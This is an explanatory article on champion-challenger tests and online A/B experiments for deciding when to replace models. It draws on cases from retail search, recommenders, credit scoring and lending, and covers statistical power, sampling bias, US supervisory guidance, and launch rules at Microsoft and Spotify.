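# Champion-challenger tests and online A/B experiments as criteria for replacing models

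## What it means to test a new model on live cases

An organisation runs a champion-challenger test to decide whether a new model should replace its current one. Each model handles its own share of real cases over the same period, and the organisation compares the business results. The name is common in lending. Technology companies run much the same comparison on their users and call it an A/B test or an online controlled experiment.

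*Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Target decided to replace part of its website's search system. Target draws candidate products from several sources. Some match the words or meaning of the query, and others favour items that are new, trending, seasonal or relevant to the region. The old system merged these lists by weighted random draws, using the same weights for every query. Target's engineers built a single model to score all the candidates together, trained on past clicks, additions to the cart and purchases, with purchases counting most. For two weeks they split live visitors at random, so that the old system and three versions of the new model each handled 5% of search traffic. The conversion rate (roughly, how often visitors buy) was 2.85% higher in relative terms under the most complete version than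 under the old system. Target has deployed the new model.

In that test the old system was the champion, the model in use, and each version of the new model was a challenger, a candidate to replace it. Online experimenters call the champion's group the control and the challenger's group the treatment. Promotion is the decision to make a challenger the new champion. *Adaptive Control*, a series by the credit-scoring company FICO, describes promotion as part of a continuous routine. In this routine, a small percentage of transactions goes through each challenger and the rest through the champion, a challenger that does better can take over, and the search for new challengers starts again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes set-ups in which a person promotes the model after comparing results, and others in which the system automatically promotes whichever version wins.

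### From stored data to full launch

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes evaluation as a funnel in which teams discard most candidates before a live test, using evidence that is easier to gather, because live experiments take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects.

The easiest way to gather evidence about a model is offline evaluation, which means scoring it on stored data without letting it affect anyone. For a search or recommendation model, the score usually reflects how high the model ranks the item that a past user went on to click, watch or buy. A team can score hundreds of candidates this way in the time one live test takes. But the stored data come from a period when the champion's rankings determined what people saw. If the champion put a good product on page six, few people clicked on it, so a challenger that would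 have put it first gets little credit.

Offline scores predict live results well in some cases and badly in others. At Target, the versions of the new model ranked in the same order offline as on live conversion. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) also found close agreement, in seven-day tests on 1% of the traffic of Discover, a feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. In *ZoRRO* (2026), however, the proposed news recommender scored higher than another model, NRMS, on held-out data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, but NRMS had the higher estimated click-through rate when both ran on the newspaper's website for six days.

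A case from the streaming service Tubi is harder to interpret because the offline and live tests compared the new model with different systems. Salle, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TubiFM*, trained one model to rank titles, rows of titles and search results. Offline, it placed the title that a viewer went on to watch among its top eight 41% more often than the best published baseline did. The live tests compared it with Tubi's own production system, which years of tuning had presumably made much stronger than the published baselines. In title ranking, it raised viewing time by 0.14%, which was not statistically significant, and Tubi did not adopt it for that purpose. Tubi did adopt it for search and for rows of titles, where it beat the production system by raising viewing time 3.9% and 0.30% respectively.

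After offline evaluation, many companies run a shadow test, in which the challenger processes live cases and the company records its outputs while the champion still makes every decision. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends this step for every machine-learning application in production. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* explains that a model that performs well on stored data can still fail in service because the incoming data have drifted or because it connects badly with the systems around it. In 2025, shadow tests covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online use cases.

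A shadow test can't measure how people react to the challenger's decisions, because nobody receives them. If the challenger ranks a different jacket first, the log records the ranking but not whether anyone would have bought the jacket. Some teams use a second model to guess how people would react. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, ran their model's search plans on Roblox's production search engine and had a language model judge the results. They learned only from an A/B test that players started more games from search with the new model.

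Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, report how such estimates held up in live tests. Their system tunes the search engine of a large online shop, and at the shadow stage a scoring model estimates the orders that each list of results would bring. One candidate showed a gain of 45.88% on that estimate, 15.48% in a live test lasting hours, and 2.73% in a live test lasting days. A second candidate's gains were 61.64%, 29.76% and 2.16%, so the candidate with the better shadow score ended with the smaller gain. Because the stages used different metrics, traffic and time windows, the team compares only the direction of the effects, not their size. The shadow stage did not reliably predict direction either. In the first two phases of another task, six candidates passed it and none produced a significant gain in the final test.

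A challenger first reaches users in a small live test, either a staged rollout or an A/B test. A staged rollout checks for failures by sending the new model a small share of traffic. At Uber, the platform automatically restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor load cross a threshold. An A/B test estimates the new model's effect, so it needs a random split, enough people and a metric chosen beforehand. Most companies also watch guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not get much worse. How much either test can show depends on how quickly outcomes arrive, which takes seconds for clicks but may take a year or more for a borrower's default.

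At full launch everyone gets the new model, so there is no longer a comparison group. If sales rise the following month, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to the model and how much to the season. One remedy is to keep a few users off the new model. *OneRanker* (2026) describes a new advertising model on Weixin Channels, a Chinese video platform. Immediately after the full rollout, the team ran a reverse experiment on 5% of traffic and measured a 2% gain in the value of sales.

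### Reading the difference between two groups

If Target had switched models on 1 December and compared that month with November, the effect of Christmas would have hidden any effect of the new model. Random assignment removes this problem because chance alone decides who gets which model. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on mistakes in interpreting Microsoft's experiments, explains that seasons, competitors' moves and other product launches affect both groups alike, so in a properly run experiment the model is the only consistent difference between them.

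An A/B test estimates the average treatment effect. Each user has two possible outcomes, one under the champion and one under the challenger, and the difference between them is the challenger's effect on that user. Nobody can observe this difference, because each user gets only one of the two models. But if users are assigned at random, the mean outcome of the treatment group minus that of the control group is an unbiased estimate of the average difference across all users. This average can be positive even if the challenger makes things worse for many users.

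Another random split of the same visitors would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from split to split. With n users in each group and the same variance in both, it is

standard error = √(2 × variance / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval excludes zero, experimenters call the result significant at the 5% level. This level is the false-alarm rate they accept, so a challenger that changes nothing will still produce a significant difference, up or down, in about one test in twenty. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an experiment on the search engine Bing that improved a key metric with a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance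 about 3% of the time if the two versions performed alike. When Microsoft reran the experiment with twice the traffic, the improvement disappeared.

Splitting users also adds statistical error to the comparison. In an A/B test, different people see each version, so the chance errors in the two groups are independent and both feed into the measured difference. Offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same stored data, so their errors tend to point the same way and partly cancel. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) shows that an A/B test can therefore pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, even though offline estimates of each algorithm's performance are much less accurate. This qualifies the usual view of A/B tests as the gold standard. Offline evaluation is still unreliable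 where the stored data favour the champion, because using the same data cancels errors that both models share but not a bias toward one of them.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a true effect of a given size. By convention experimenters want at least 80%, and that requirement fixes how many users they need. For a result to count as significant, the estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × variance / effect², which practitioners round up:

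n = 16 × variance / effect²

Here n is the number of users in each group. The simple formula assumes groups of equal size and equal variance, as Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* notes.

If 5% of a shop's visitors buy and a challenger might raise that to 5.1%, a 2% relative gain, the effect to detect is 0.001. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The formula therefore gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001², or 760,000 users in each group and about 1.5 million altogether. Even then, if the measured gain were exactly 2%, its confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 3.4%. Because the effect is squared in the formula, detecting a 1% gain would take four times as many users, about 3 million per group. Target was large enough to plan its experiment to detect a 1% change in conversion.

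*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) warns that a test that is too small will miss real improvements. People are also tempted to read its "not significant" result as "no effect". One experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page measured a 0.5% rise in page views, which was large enough to matter to the business but not statistically significant. The confidence interval extended about 5% in either direction, and the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more, so it could not show whether page views had changed. When a small test does give a significant result, the estimate probably exaggerates the true effect, because only an unusually large difference could have reached significance.

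### Whether a higher number means a better model

When a challenger wins a test, three questions are easy to confuse: whether the metric moved, whether the challenger caused the change, and whether the challenger is better.

The confidence interval helps show whether the metric moved, and random assignment makes the interval trustworthy. If the experiment ran as planned, random assignment also establishes what caused the change. Microsoft first checks the number of users in each group. If the groups were meant to be equal but their sizes differ by more than chance allows, something has interfered with the sampling, and the results are usually worthless. This check misses subtler faults. Skype once tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and found that call metrics had changed, which made no sense. The new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, giving it more time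 to upload usage records. The call metrics changed because the amount of data reaching Microsoft had changed.

Randomisation cannot settle whether the challenger is better, because that depends on what the metric stands for. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which the mail button on the MSN home page opened a desktop program instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Confused users were probably clicking repeatedly in the hope that the button would work as before, and trying its neighbour to see whether that was broken too. Microsoft stopped the experiment early. A metric can also fall when a change is an improvement. When MSN moved a block of links higher up the page, revenue rose but the block's click-through rate fell by 40%, because three times as many people saw it while clicks rose by only 74%.

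On less common queries, which make up about two-thirds of Target's search traffic, the new model raised conversion, the company's main objective, by roughly 2% and lowered the click-through rate by a little more than 2%. Both changes were significant. Gaydhani and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a model trained to prioritize purchases over clicks. The results could mean that shoppers found the right product with less searching, but they could also mean that people who came to browse found less that they wanted to open.

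## Champion-challenger testing in lending

Lenders compared policies on live customers well before websites did. *Experiments in a Credit Card Center*, from an early volume of the journal *Interfaces*, describes how a large company used designed experiments to learn how its policies affected cardholders' behaviour. In the mid-1980s FICO built the practice into TRIAD, software that lenders worldwide use to manage credit accounts.

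FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes the usual design. Each challenger differs from the champion in one respect and handles less than 10% of cases, to limit the damage from a bad idea. A lender might test higher credit limit offers on 10% of its customers and a new debt collection method on another 10%, and keep the other 80% on the champion.

Online A/B tests can compare several systems on small shares of traffic, as champion-challenger tests do. Target, for example, gave four search systems 5% of its traffic each. FICO, which sells champion-challenger software, overstates the difference between the two methods by describing A/B testing as an even split between two versions of something simple, such as the colour of a button. A bad challenger does longer-lasting harm in lending than in online retail, because a shop can withdraw a poor search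 ranking the same day, while a lender that has approved the wrong applicants will be collecting from them for years.

Capital One, the American credit card company, built its business on mass testing. Clemons and Thatcher, in *Capital One*, link its success to targeted marketing based on how profitable each customer was. Roy Stephenson's *The Power of Data-Driven Marketing* describes how two consultants took the idea to banks across the United States in the late 1980s, persuaded only a small regional institution in Virginia, and saw their first mailings fail repeatedly. Pfeifer's teaching case, *Capital One Financial Corporation* (1996), gives some sense of the scale that followed. The company had to choose which of 12 card products to mail to which customers, and students who do the accompanying exercise can plan two rounds of mailings to as many as 750,000 people. Independent evidence on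 how well the tests worked is scarce. Capital One declined to take part in a book about it published by HarperCollins Leadership (2020), so the book relies on press articles, case studies and the company's own statements.

Within weeks of a mailing, a lender knows who wants a card, but not who will repay. A higher response rate can come with worse repayment, because a generous offer attracts people whom other lenders have refused.

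### A score and the strategy around it

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to default. To make a loan, the lender also needs a cut-off (the riskiest score it will accept), a price and a credit limit. The score and these rules together form a strategy. FICO uses "champion" to mean all the models and business rules behind a decision.

The difference matters because a strategy can win without a better score. Lenders calculate the expected loss on an account as

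expected loss = probability of default × amount owed at default × share of that amount lost

If 4% of customers default, each owing $4,000, and the lender loses 75% of that, the expected loss is $120 per account. Suppose the challenger combines a new score with lower limits, so that customers who default owe only $2,000. The expected loss falls to $60 even if the new score predicts no better than the old one. To test the score alone, the lender has to hold the approval rate, prices and limits fixed. It can change everything together to test the whole strategy, but it should then compare profit, because lower limits also reduce interest income.

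Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an American car lender that randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or an automated system. In a sample of 140,000, the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans. They also defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points from the human underwriters' default rate of 23.5%.

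The automated system set prices as well as choosing borrowers, and its loans carried higher interest rates. The extra profit therefore came from some mixture of better prediction and higher pricing. The human underwriters had a reason to price low because, as Jansen and colleagues explain, they earned commission and had to outbid several other lenders for each loan. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on risky and complex ones.

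### Comparing two scores

Before a lender uses a new scoring model to make loans, it usually checks how well the model ranks past borrowers by risk. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defaulters the model would catch against the share of good borrowers it would wrongly flag, at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

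Many banks quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is the same information on a scale where guessing scores zero:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a Gini of 0.40. Both measures depend only on the order in which the model ranks people. Doubling everyone's estimated risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but a lender that set prices by the doubled estimates would overcharge every customer. The AUC also averages over all possible cut-offs, while a lender uses one.

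At that cut-off, the choice between the two models affects only the applicants on whom they disagree, who are called the swap set. The lender makes the same decision about everyone else whichever model it uses. Suppose each model approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 4,500 people pass both. Another 500 then pass only the champion, and a different 500 pass only the challenger. Promoting the challenger would replace the first 500 with the second, and the lender's entire gain or loss would come from that exchange.

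Suppose 3% of the 4,500 people whom both models approve go on to default, which makes 135 defaults. If 65 of the 500 people only the champion approves also default, and 45 of the 500 only the challenger approves, the champion ends with 200 defaults among 5,000 loans (4.0%) and the challenger with 180 (3.6%). The gap of 0.4 points over the whole portfolio comes from a gap of four points (13% against 9%) within the swap set.

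### A live test from application to promotion

To test this challenger live, a lender with 100,000 applications a month first writes down what counts as a default, for example falling 90 days behind within twelve months, and which result will decide between the models. It then randomly assigns 10% of applicants to the challenger. It has to do this before either model affects the outcome, and keep repeat applicants in their original group. Otherwise someone rejected by one model could get a second chance with the other.

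Each model approves half of its applicants, on the same terms, so a month's intake produces 45,000 loans under the champion and 5,000 under the challenger. Then the lender waits for a year. Say the default rates come out at the 4.0% and 3.6% of the example above. For groups of unequal size, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is a group's default rate and n its number of loans. Here that gives √(0.04 × 0.96/45,000 + 0.036 × 0.964/5,000), or 0.28 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.4 points is only 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a challenger that is 0.15 points worse to one that is 0.95 points better.

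For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error has to fall to 0.14 points, half its present size. That takes about four times as many loans, or four months' intake. The last of those loans must then be observed for twelve months, so the lender gets the result about sixteen months after the test began.

The small challenger group accounts for almost 90% of the variance. An even split would reach the same statistical power with about six weeks of applications, but it would apply an untried model to half of all applicants.

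The lender can save time more safely by recording what both models would have decided about every applicant. It can then leave out the people whom both models approve, because on equal terms they have the same expected default rate in both groups and only add noise to the comparison. That leaves 4,500 loans in the champion's group that only the champion would have approved, of which 13% defaulted, and 500 in the challenger's group that only the challenger would have approved, of which 9% defaulted. The standard error of this four-point gap is 1.4 points, so one month's intake is enough for a significant result. The method works only if the two groups get identical terms. Its benefit depends on the size of the swap set, and it does not shorten the twelve-month wait.

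Default rates can also mislead when the two models approve different numbers of people. Suppose a good loan earns $200 and a default costs $3,000. From 10,000 applications, the champion's 4,800 good loans and 200 defaults yield $360,000, and the challenger's 4,820 good loans and 180 defaults yield $424,000. A more cautious challenger with the same 3.6% default rate as the first, but only 4,000 approvals, would yield about $339,000, less than the champion despite its lower default rate. It is safer to compare profit per application, counting rejected applicants as zero. Jansen and colleagues could not do this for the car lender because their data left out rejected applications, so they relied on the two sides having made roughly equal numbers of loans.

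Some challengers are still improving while the lender tests them. When a new source of data appears, such as customers' bank transactions, the lender has years of loan records without it and only a few recent ones with it. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, ask when such a lender should switch, when it should give up, and when it should go on collecting data. In the simplest version, the challenger's monthly advantage after t months of data is g − c/t^α. Here g is its eventual advantage, c measures how far behind that it starts, and α is how fast it learns. If the lender will need a model for T months in all, switching at month t earns

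(T − t) × (g − c/t^α)

A longer trial increases the second factor but reduces the first. For a long horizon, the product is largest when t is near (αcT/g)^(1/(1+α)), so the best trial length grows with T, but more slowly. With α = 0.5, a horizon eight times as long justifies a trial four times as long. The one-off cost of switching has little effect on when to decide, though it can determine whether switching is worthwhile.

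No lender knows α in advance, so Digalakis and colleagues compare practical rules on real credit data. Judging the challenger at each review by its current results sometimes led to discarding a good one after a noisy early reading. A single evaluation on a fixed date did well only when the date happened to be right. The best rule projected the recent trend forward and came close to the result of perfect foresight. A lender can therefore be right to drop a slowly improving challenger that would eventually have beaten the champion.

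Lenders can promote a challenger gradually or after staff review. The car lender moved more applications to its automated system as managers came to trust it. The system for small Malaysian businesses described in *AI-BAAM* (2025) notifies bank officers when a challenger consistently does better than the champion, and the officers review the results before promoting it.

### Applicants who leave no repayment record

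The champion has an advantage if a lender compares the two models on past loans to avoid the sixteen-month wait, because the champion chose those loans. Of the 10,000 applicants in the example, the lender would know how the 500 approved only by the champion repaid, but not how the 500 approved only by the challenger would have repaid, because the champion turned them down. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which whether a case has a known outcome depends on an earlier decision. Stored clicks favour the ranking that people saw in the same respect.

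Comparing models on past loans can also be biased against the champion. The champion has already rejected the applicants it considered riskiest, so the data lack the cases it could most easily tell apart from the rest, and its AUC is lower than it would be among all applicants. The AUC of a challenger that ranks people differently falls less. A lender that looks only at past loans therefore can't be sure which model the comparison favors.

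*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the error that comes from testing a credit model only on approved loans. It uses rare data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Among Monedo's ordinary approvals, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% in the random sample. When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from ordinary approvals alone, the estimate missed the true value by about 0.12, which is more than the difference between most rival models. The error was starker in their simulation, where a lender that tested its model on past approvals would have expected about 1.4% of its loans to go bad, but the figure among new applicants was 21%.

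One response is reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as a set of techniques for assigning outcomes to rejected cases. The crudest technique counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another trains a model on approved borrowers and treats its predictions for rejected applicants as their outcomes. A third, called parcelling, sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores.

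These methods cost almost nothing because they require no lending, but the outcomes they add are guesses from models trained without data on how such applicants repay. On Monedo's random sample, a model trained only on approved borrowers had an AUC of 0.798. Counting all rejected applicants as defaulters reduced the AUC to 0.668, while parcelling raised it only to 0.804. The most successful method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, reached 0.817. It excludes the rejected applicants who least resemble past borrowers and adds only those for whom a simple model gives a confident prediction.

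Correcting the evaluation helped much more than correcting the training. The evaluation procedure gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, with the probability of default taken from an existing score. It calculates the AUC, then repeats the draw many times and averages the results. The typical error in the AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. A lender using this method to decide how many applicants to approve could raise its profit by about 8%, according to an estimate based on assumed loan sizes and interest rates. The method needs an existing score that has some predictive value for rejected applicants.

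A lender that approves some would-be rejects at random can see whether they repay instead of guessing. If it approves 2% of them, each one represents fifty, and it can weight their repayment records accordingly. But this leads to more defaults. At its usual default rate of 39%, Monedo would have had about 770 bad loans among those 1,967. The actual rate was 66%, which meant about 1,300 bad loans. If each loan was $375, the average that Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit estimate, the 530 extra bad loans put about $200,000 of principal at risk. For a car lender with loans of $20,000, the same number would put more than $10 million at risk. Some borrowers are harmed too, because they end up with a default on their record from a loan that the lender expected to fail. A lender can reduce both the losses and the harm to borrowers by approving at random only people just below the cut-off,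 or by lending them less, but it then learns nothing about applicants with lower scores.

A live champion-challenger test supplies some of the missing repayment data, because the challenger approves some applicants whom the champion would have rejected. Applicants whom both models reject still have no repayment record. If the lender then trains the next model on loans the winner approved, that gap carries over to the next test.

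### Replacing the champion every month

Lenders can also retrain their models continually and compare the versions. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) describes a system that does this for models of the probability of default. At each round, the system trains a logistic regression, a neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). It trains each type twice, once with the latest loans added to the old data and once with the oldest loans also dropped. The eight challengers and the current champion then score the same batch of recent loans, which is kept out of the challengers' training data. The model with the highest AUC becomes the champion for the next round, after people have checked which variables drive its scores.

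Amed and colleagues tested PDx for twelve rounds on three sets of past loans: personal loans from the American platform Lending Club, loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, and two-wheeler loans from a digital lender in India. They compared it with the model that won the first round, which they left unchanged.

| Loans | AUC in round 1 | Unchanged model, round 12 | PDx, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
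| Lending Club | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| Small Business Administration | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheelers | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

(For the Indian loans, the paper's summary of final results prints 0.725 for PDx. Its month-by-month results give 0.628, which also fits the gain of about three points that it reports.)

The unchanged model got worse on all three sets, and PDx ended ahead of it on each. On the Lending Club loans, the 30% of borrowers that PDx ranked riskiest included 55.4% of the defaulters, compared with 53.2% for the unchanged model. On the Indian loans, though, retraining only slowed the decline, and PDx fell from 0.657 to 0.588 by the tenth month before recovering a little.

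Its rule for promotion is also loose, because any lead is enough, however small. In each of the first two updates on the Lending Club data, the system promoted one version of XGBoost over the other, with leads of 0.001 and then 0.003. Differences that small may be due to chance, so a lender that followed the rule would sometimes do the work of replacing a model for no gain.

PDx evaluates models offline by replaying old loans in date order, although it uses the language of live testing. Every loan in the data had already passed a lender's approval process, which Amed and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The study gives good evidence that credit models deteriorate over time and that retraining helps them rank approved borrowers, but it can't show what would happen to profit if each new champion began choosing the borrowers. Even continual retraining lags behind current lending, because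 with a twelve-month definition of default, the newest loans a lender can learn from are already a year old.

### What US supervisors expect of a replacement

In an American bank, beating the champion is only part of the case for a new model. From 2011, supervisors' main guidance on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The OCC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), had the same text and replaced its 2000 guidance on model validation. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how banks came to apply the guidance. Validators asked whether a model's design made sense, compared its predictions with outcomes, and kept monitoring it in use. Developers could do some of the early testing, but independent reviewers had to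 examine their work critically.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models the same day.

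SR 26-2 does not mention champion-challenger testing. Its closest reference is a passing mention of "benchmarking to other models" as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate directly. It also calls for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and a live test provides good data for this. But the agencies expect that banks will generally validate a model before first using it. A challenger that receives 10% of applications is already being used to decide who gets a loan, so on a natural reading the bank should validate it before the test begins. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it if it takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

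The guidance fits a test of a score better than a test of a strategy, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A new score is clearly a model, but a simple rule that halves credit limits may not be. The agencies also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which they call novel and rapidly evolving, so banks must decide for themselves how to govern these systems. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, notes that the regulators have committed to a formal request for information about them.

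SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they leave open the possibility of action against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank could therefore promote a challenger on its test result alone without being criticised for departing from the guidance, but it would have a weaker defence if the loans performed badly.

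The agencies do keep the central idea of the older guidance, "effective challenge". It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The term does not refer to a challenger model. The agencies mention conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and the groups that validate them. In a champion-challenger test, the team that built the challenger wants it to win, and may also have chosen the definition of default, the groups of customers to include and the date on which to stop. A reviewer can check whether the team made those choices before it saw any results. Montgomery and Sweeney, who worked as data scientists at Capital One, warn in *Using Experimentation for Sound Decision Making* that biased or misread experiments can cost millions of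 dollars.

Even a flawless test covers only the conditions in which it ran. In the worked example, the challenger did better than the champion over sixteen months of one economy. A reviewer would ask who the 500 extra borrowers in each 10,000 were, and why the challenger approved them. If most were self-employed people with high recent incomes, a recession could undo the whole gain, and the test results would not have shown that risk. COVID-19 was a shock of this kind. Khoei's *When Models Fail* uses it to study how automated underwriting of car loans performs when the data suddenly become less reliable, and whether this helps explain why lenders have adopted such systems so unevenly.

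Reviewers can also look at the bank's other models. The agencies ask banks to consider risks that build up across models, such as several of them relying on the same data. If the challenger's advantage comes from a data supplier that the bank's fraud and pricing models also use, promoting it makes the bank more dependent on that supplier, however well the challenger did in the test. The bank might still promote the challenger, but set lower limits for the new borrowers and keep the old score ready in case the data fail.

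## How an online experiment becomes a decision to launch

The largest technology companies start more than 100 experimental treatments every working day, according to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). They can't spend months reviewing each one, as a bank can with a single challenger, so they need standard rules for turning results into decisions. The same rules cover new models and other product changes, such as a different page layout.

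### How often good ideas fail

Companies decide by experiment because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Every feature that enters an experiment at Spotify has already passed an internal review, according to Rydberg (2026) in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*. Yet Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates, the share of ideas that truly improved the metric a company cared about, and found that most ideas fail.

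| Company | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

A failed idea can also do harm. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites Microsoft's estimate that a third of its ideas help, a third do nothing and a third make things worse. At that rate, launching every idea would introduce about as many harmful changes as useful ones.

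The success rates are rough because companies count differently. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments produce a winner in the two divisions that run most of the company's tests. But many of those tests check only that a change to the underlying software does no damage, and Spotify counts an experiment again each time a team restarts it after a bug. Kohavi and Chen warn against treating ideas and experiments as the same thing.

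Rydberg argues that testing matters more now that AI tools have made software cheap to build, because the cost of building used to stop many weak ideas. In his example, half of a team's ideas succeed. When the team goes from building 10 features a quarter to 40, the number that make the product worse rises from 5 to 20. His example counts every unsuccessful feature as harmful, but by Microsoft's figures, about half of them would have no effect.

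A low success rate also makes each win less convincing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments, and 100 of the ideas are real improvements. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. The other 900 ideas do not help, but at the usual 5% significance level about 2.5% of them will look significantly better by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false wins. About 22% of the company's wins are therefore false. In general,

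share of wins that are false = α(1 − s) / (α(1 − s) + power × s)

where s is the success rate and α is 0.025, the chance that a useless idea looks significantly better. With only 20% power, the company would detect 20 real improvements and still get the same 22 or 23 false wins, so more than half its wins would be false.

Kohavi and colleagues apply this reasoning to a test that a website called GuessTheTest published under a headline about a 337% rise in conversions. Three of 82 visitors to the old page converted, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, and the p-value was 0.009. Even a 10% rise would be unusually large for a single change, and detecting one would have taken about 41,600 visitors to each page. The test had 3% power to detect a rise of that size. Even at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, a significant result from a test with such low power has a 63% chance of being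 false. Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating any experiment with a surprising result.

### Microsoft's four kinds of metric

Most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a few to decide whether to launch. Dmitriev and colleagues sort the metrics into four kinds.

Data quality metrics, such as the number of users in each group, show whether the experiment ran properly. The team looks at them first.

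The overall evaluation criterion defines success. It is ideally a single metric, which may combine several others. It has to respond within the few weeks a test lasts and still indicate long-term value to the business and its users.

Guardrail metrics are metrics that must not get much worse. On Bing and MSN, page load time is usually one. Almost any new feature makes a page slightly larger and slower, so Microsoft accepts small slowdowns but generally forbids large ones.

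Local and diagnostic metrics track individual parts of the product, such as clicks on one block of links. They help explain why the overall criterion changed, but they are poor measures of success because a team can easily raise clicks on one part of a search page by taking them from another. Raising clicks on the whole page is very hard.

Teams need to interpret the four kinds of metric together. In one MSN experiment, links on the home page opened in a new browser tab, and the average loading time of the home page rose by 8.32%. The average rose because the treatment group made fewer quick reloads. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloads a page quickly because the browser has kept a copy. People in the treatment group still had the page open in the old tab, so they loaded it 7.8% fewer times. A team that looked only at loading time would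 have seen a serious guardrail failure and blamed the new feature for slowing the site down.

Microsoft advises its teams to compute a core set of metrics in every experiment on a product, whichever feature they are testing. Otherwise, a team working on search might never learn that it had harmed something else.

### Spotify's launch rule

A criterion that combines several metrics settles conflicts between them in advance, because its weights fix how much of one the company will give up for another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, point out the drawbacks. Designing such a criterion takes long research and agreement across the company, a varied business may need more than one, and experimenters can find a complicated formula hard to interpret. Spotify instead tests each metric separately and combines the results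 with a fixed rule. Its platform recommends a launch only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric is significantly better under the challenger.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior, meaning that the test gives evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.
- No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
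- No check on the quality of the experiment fails.

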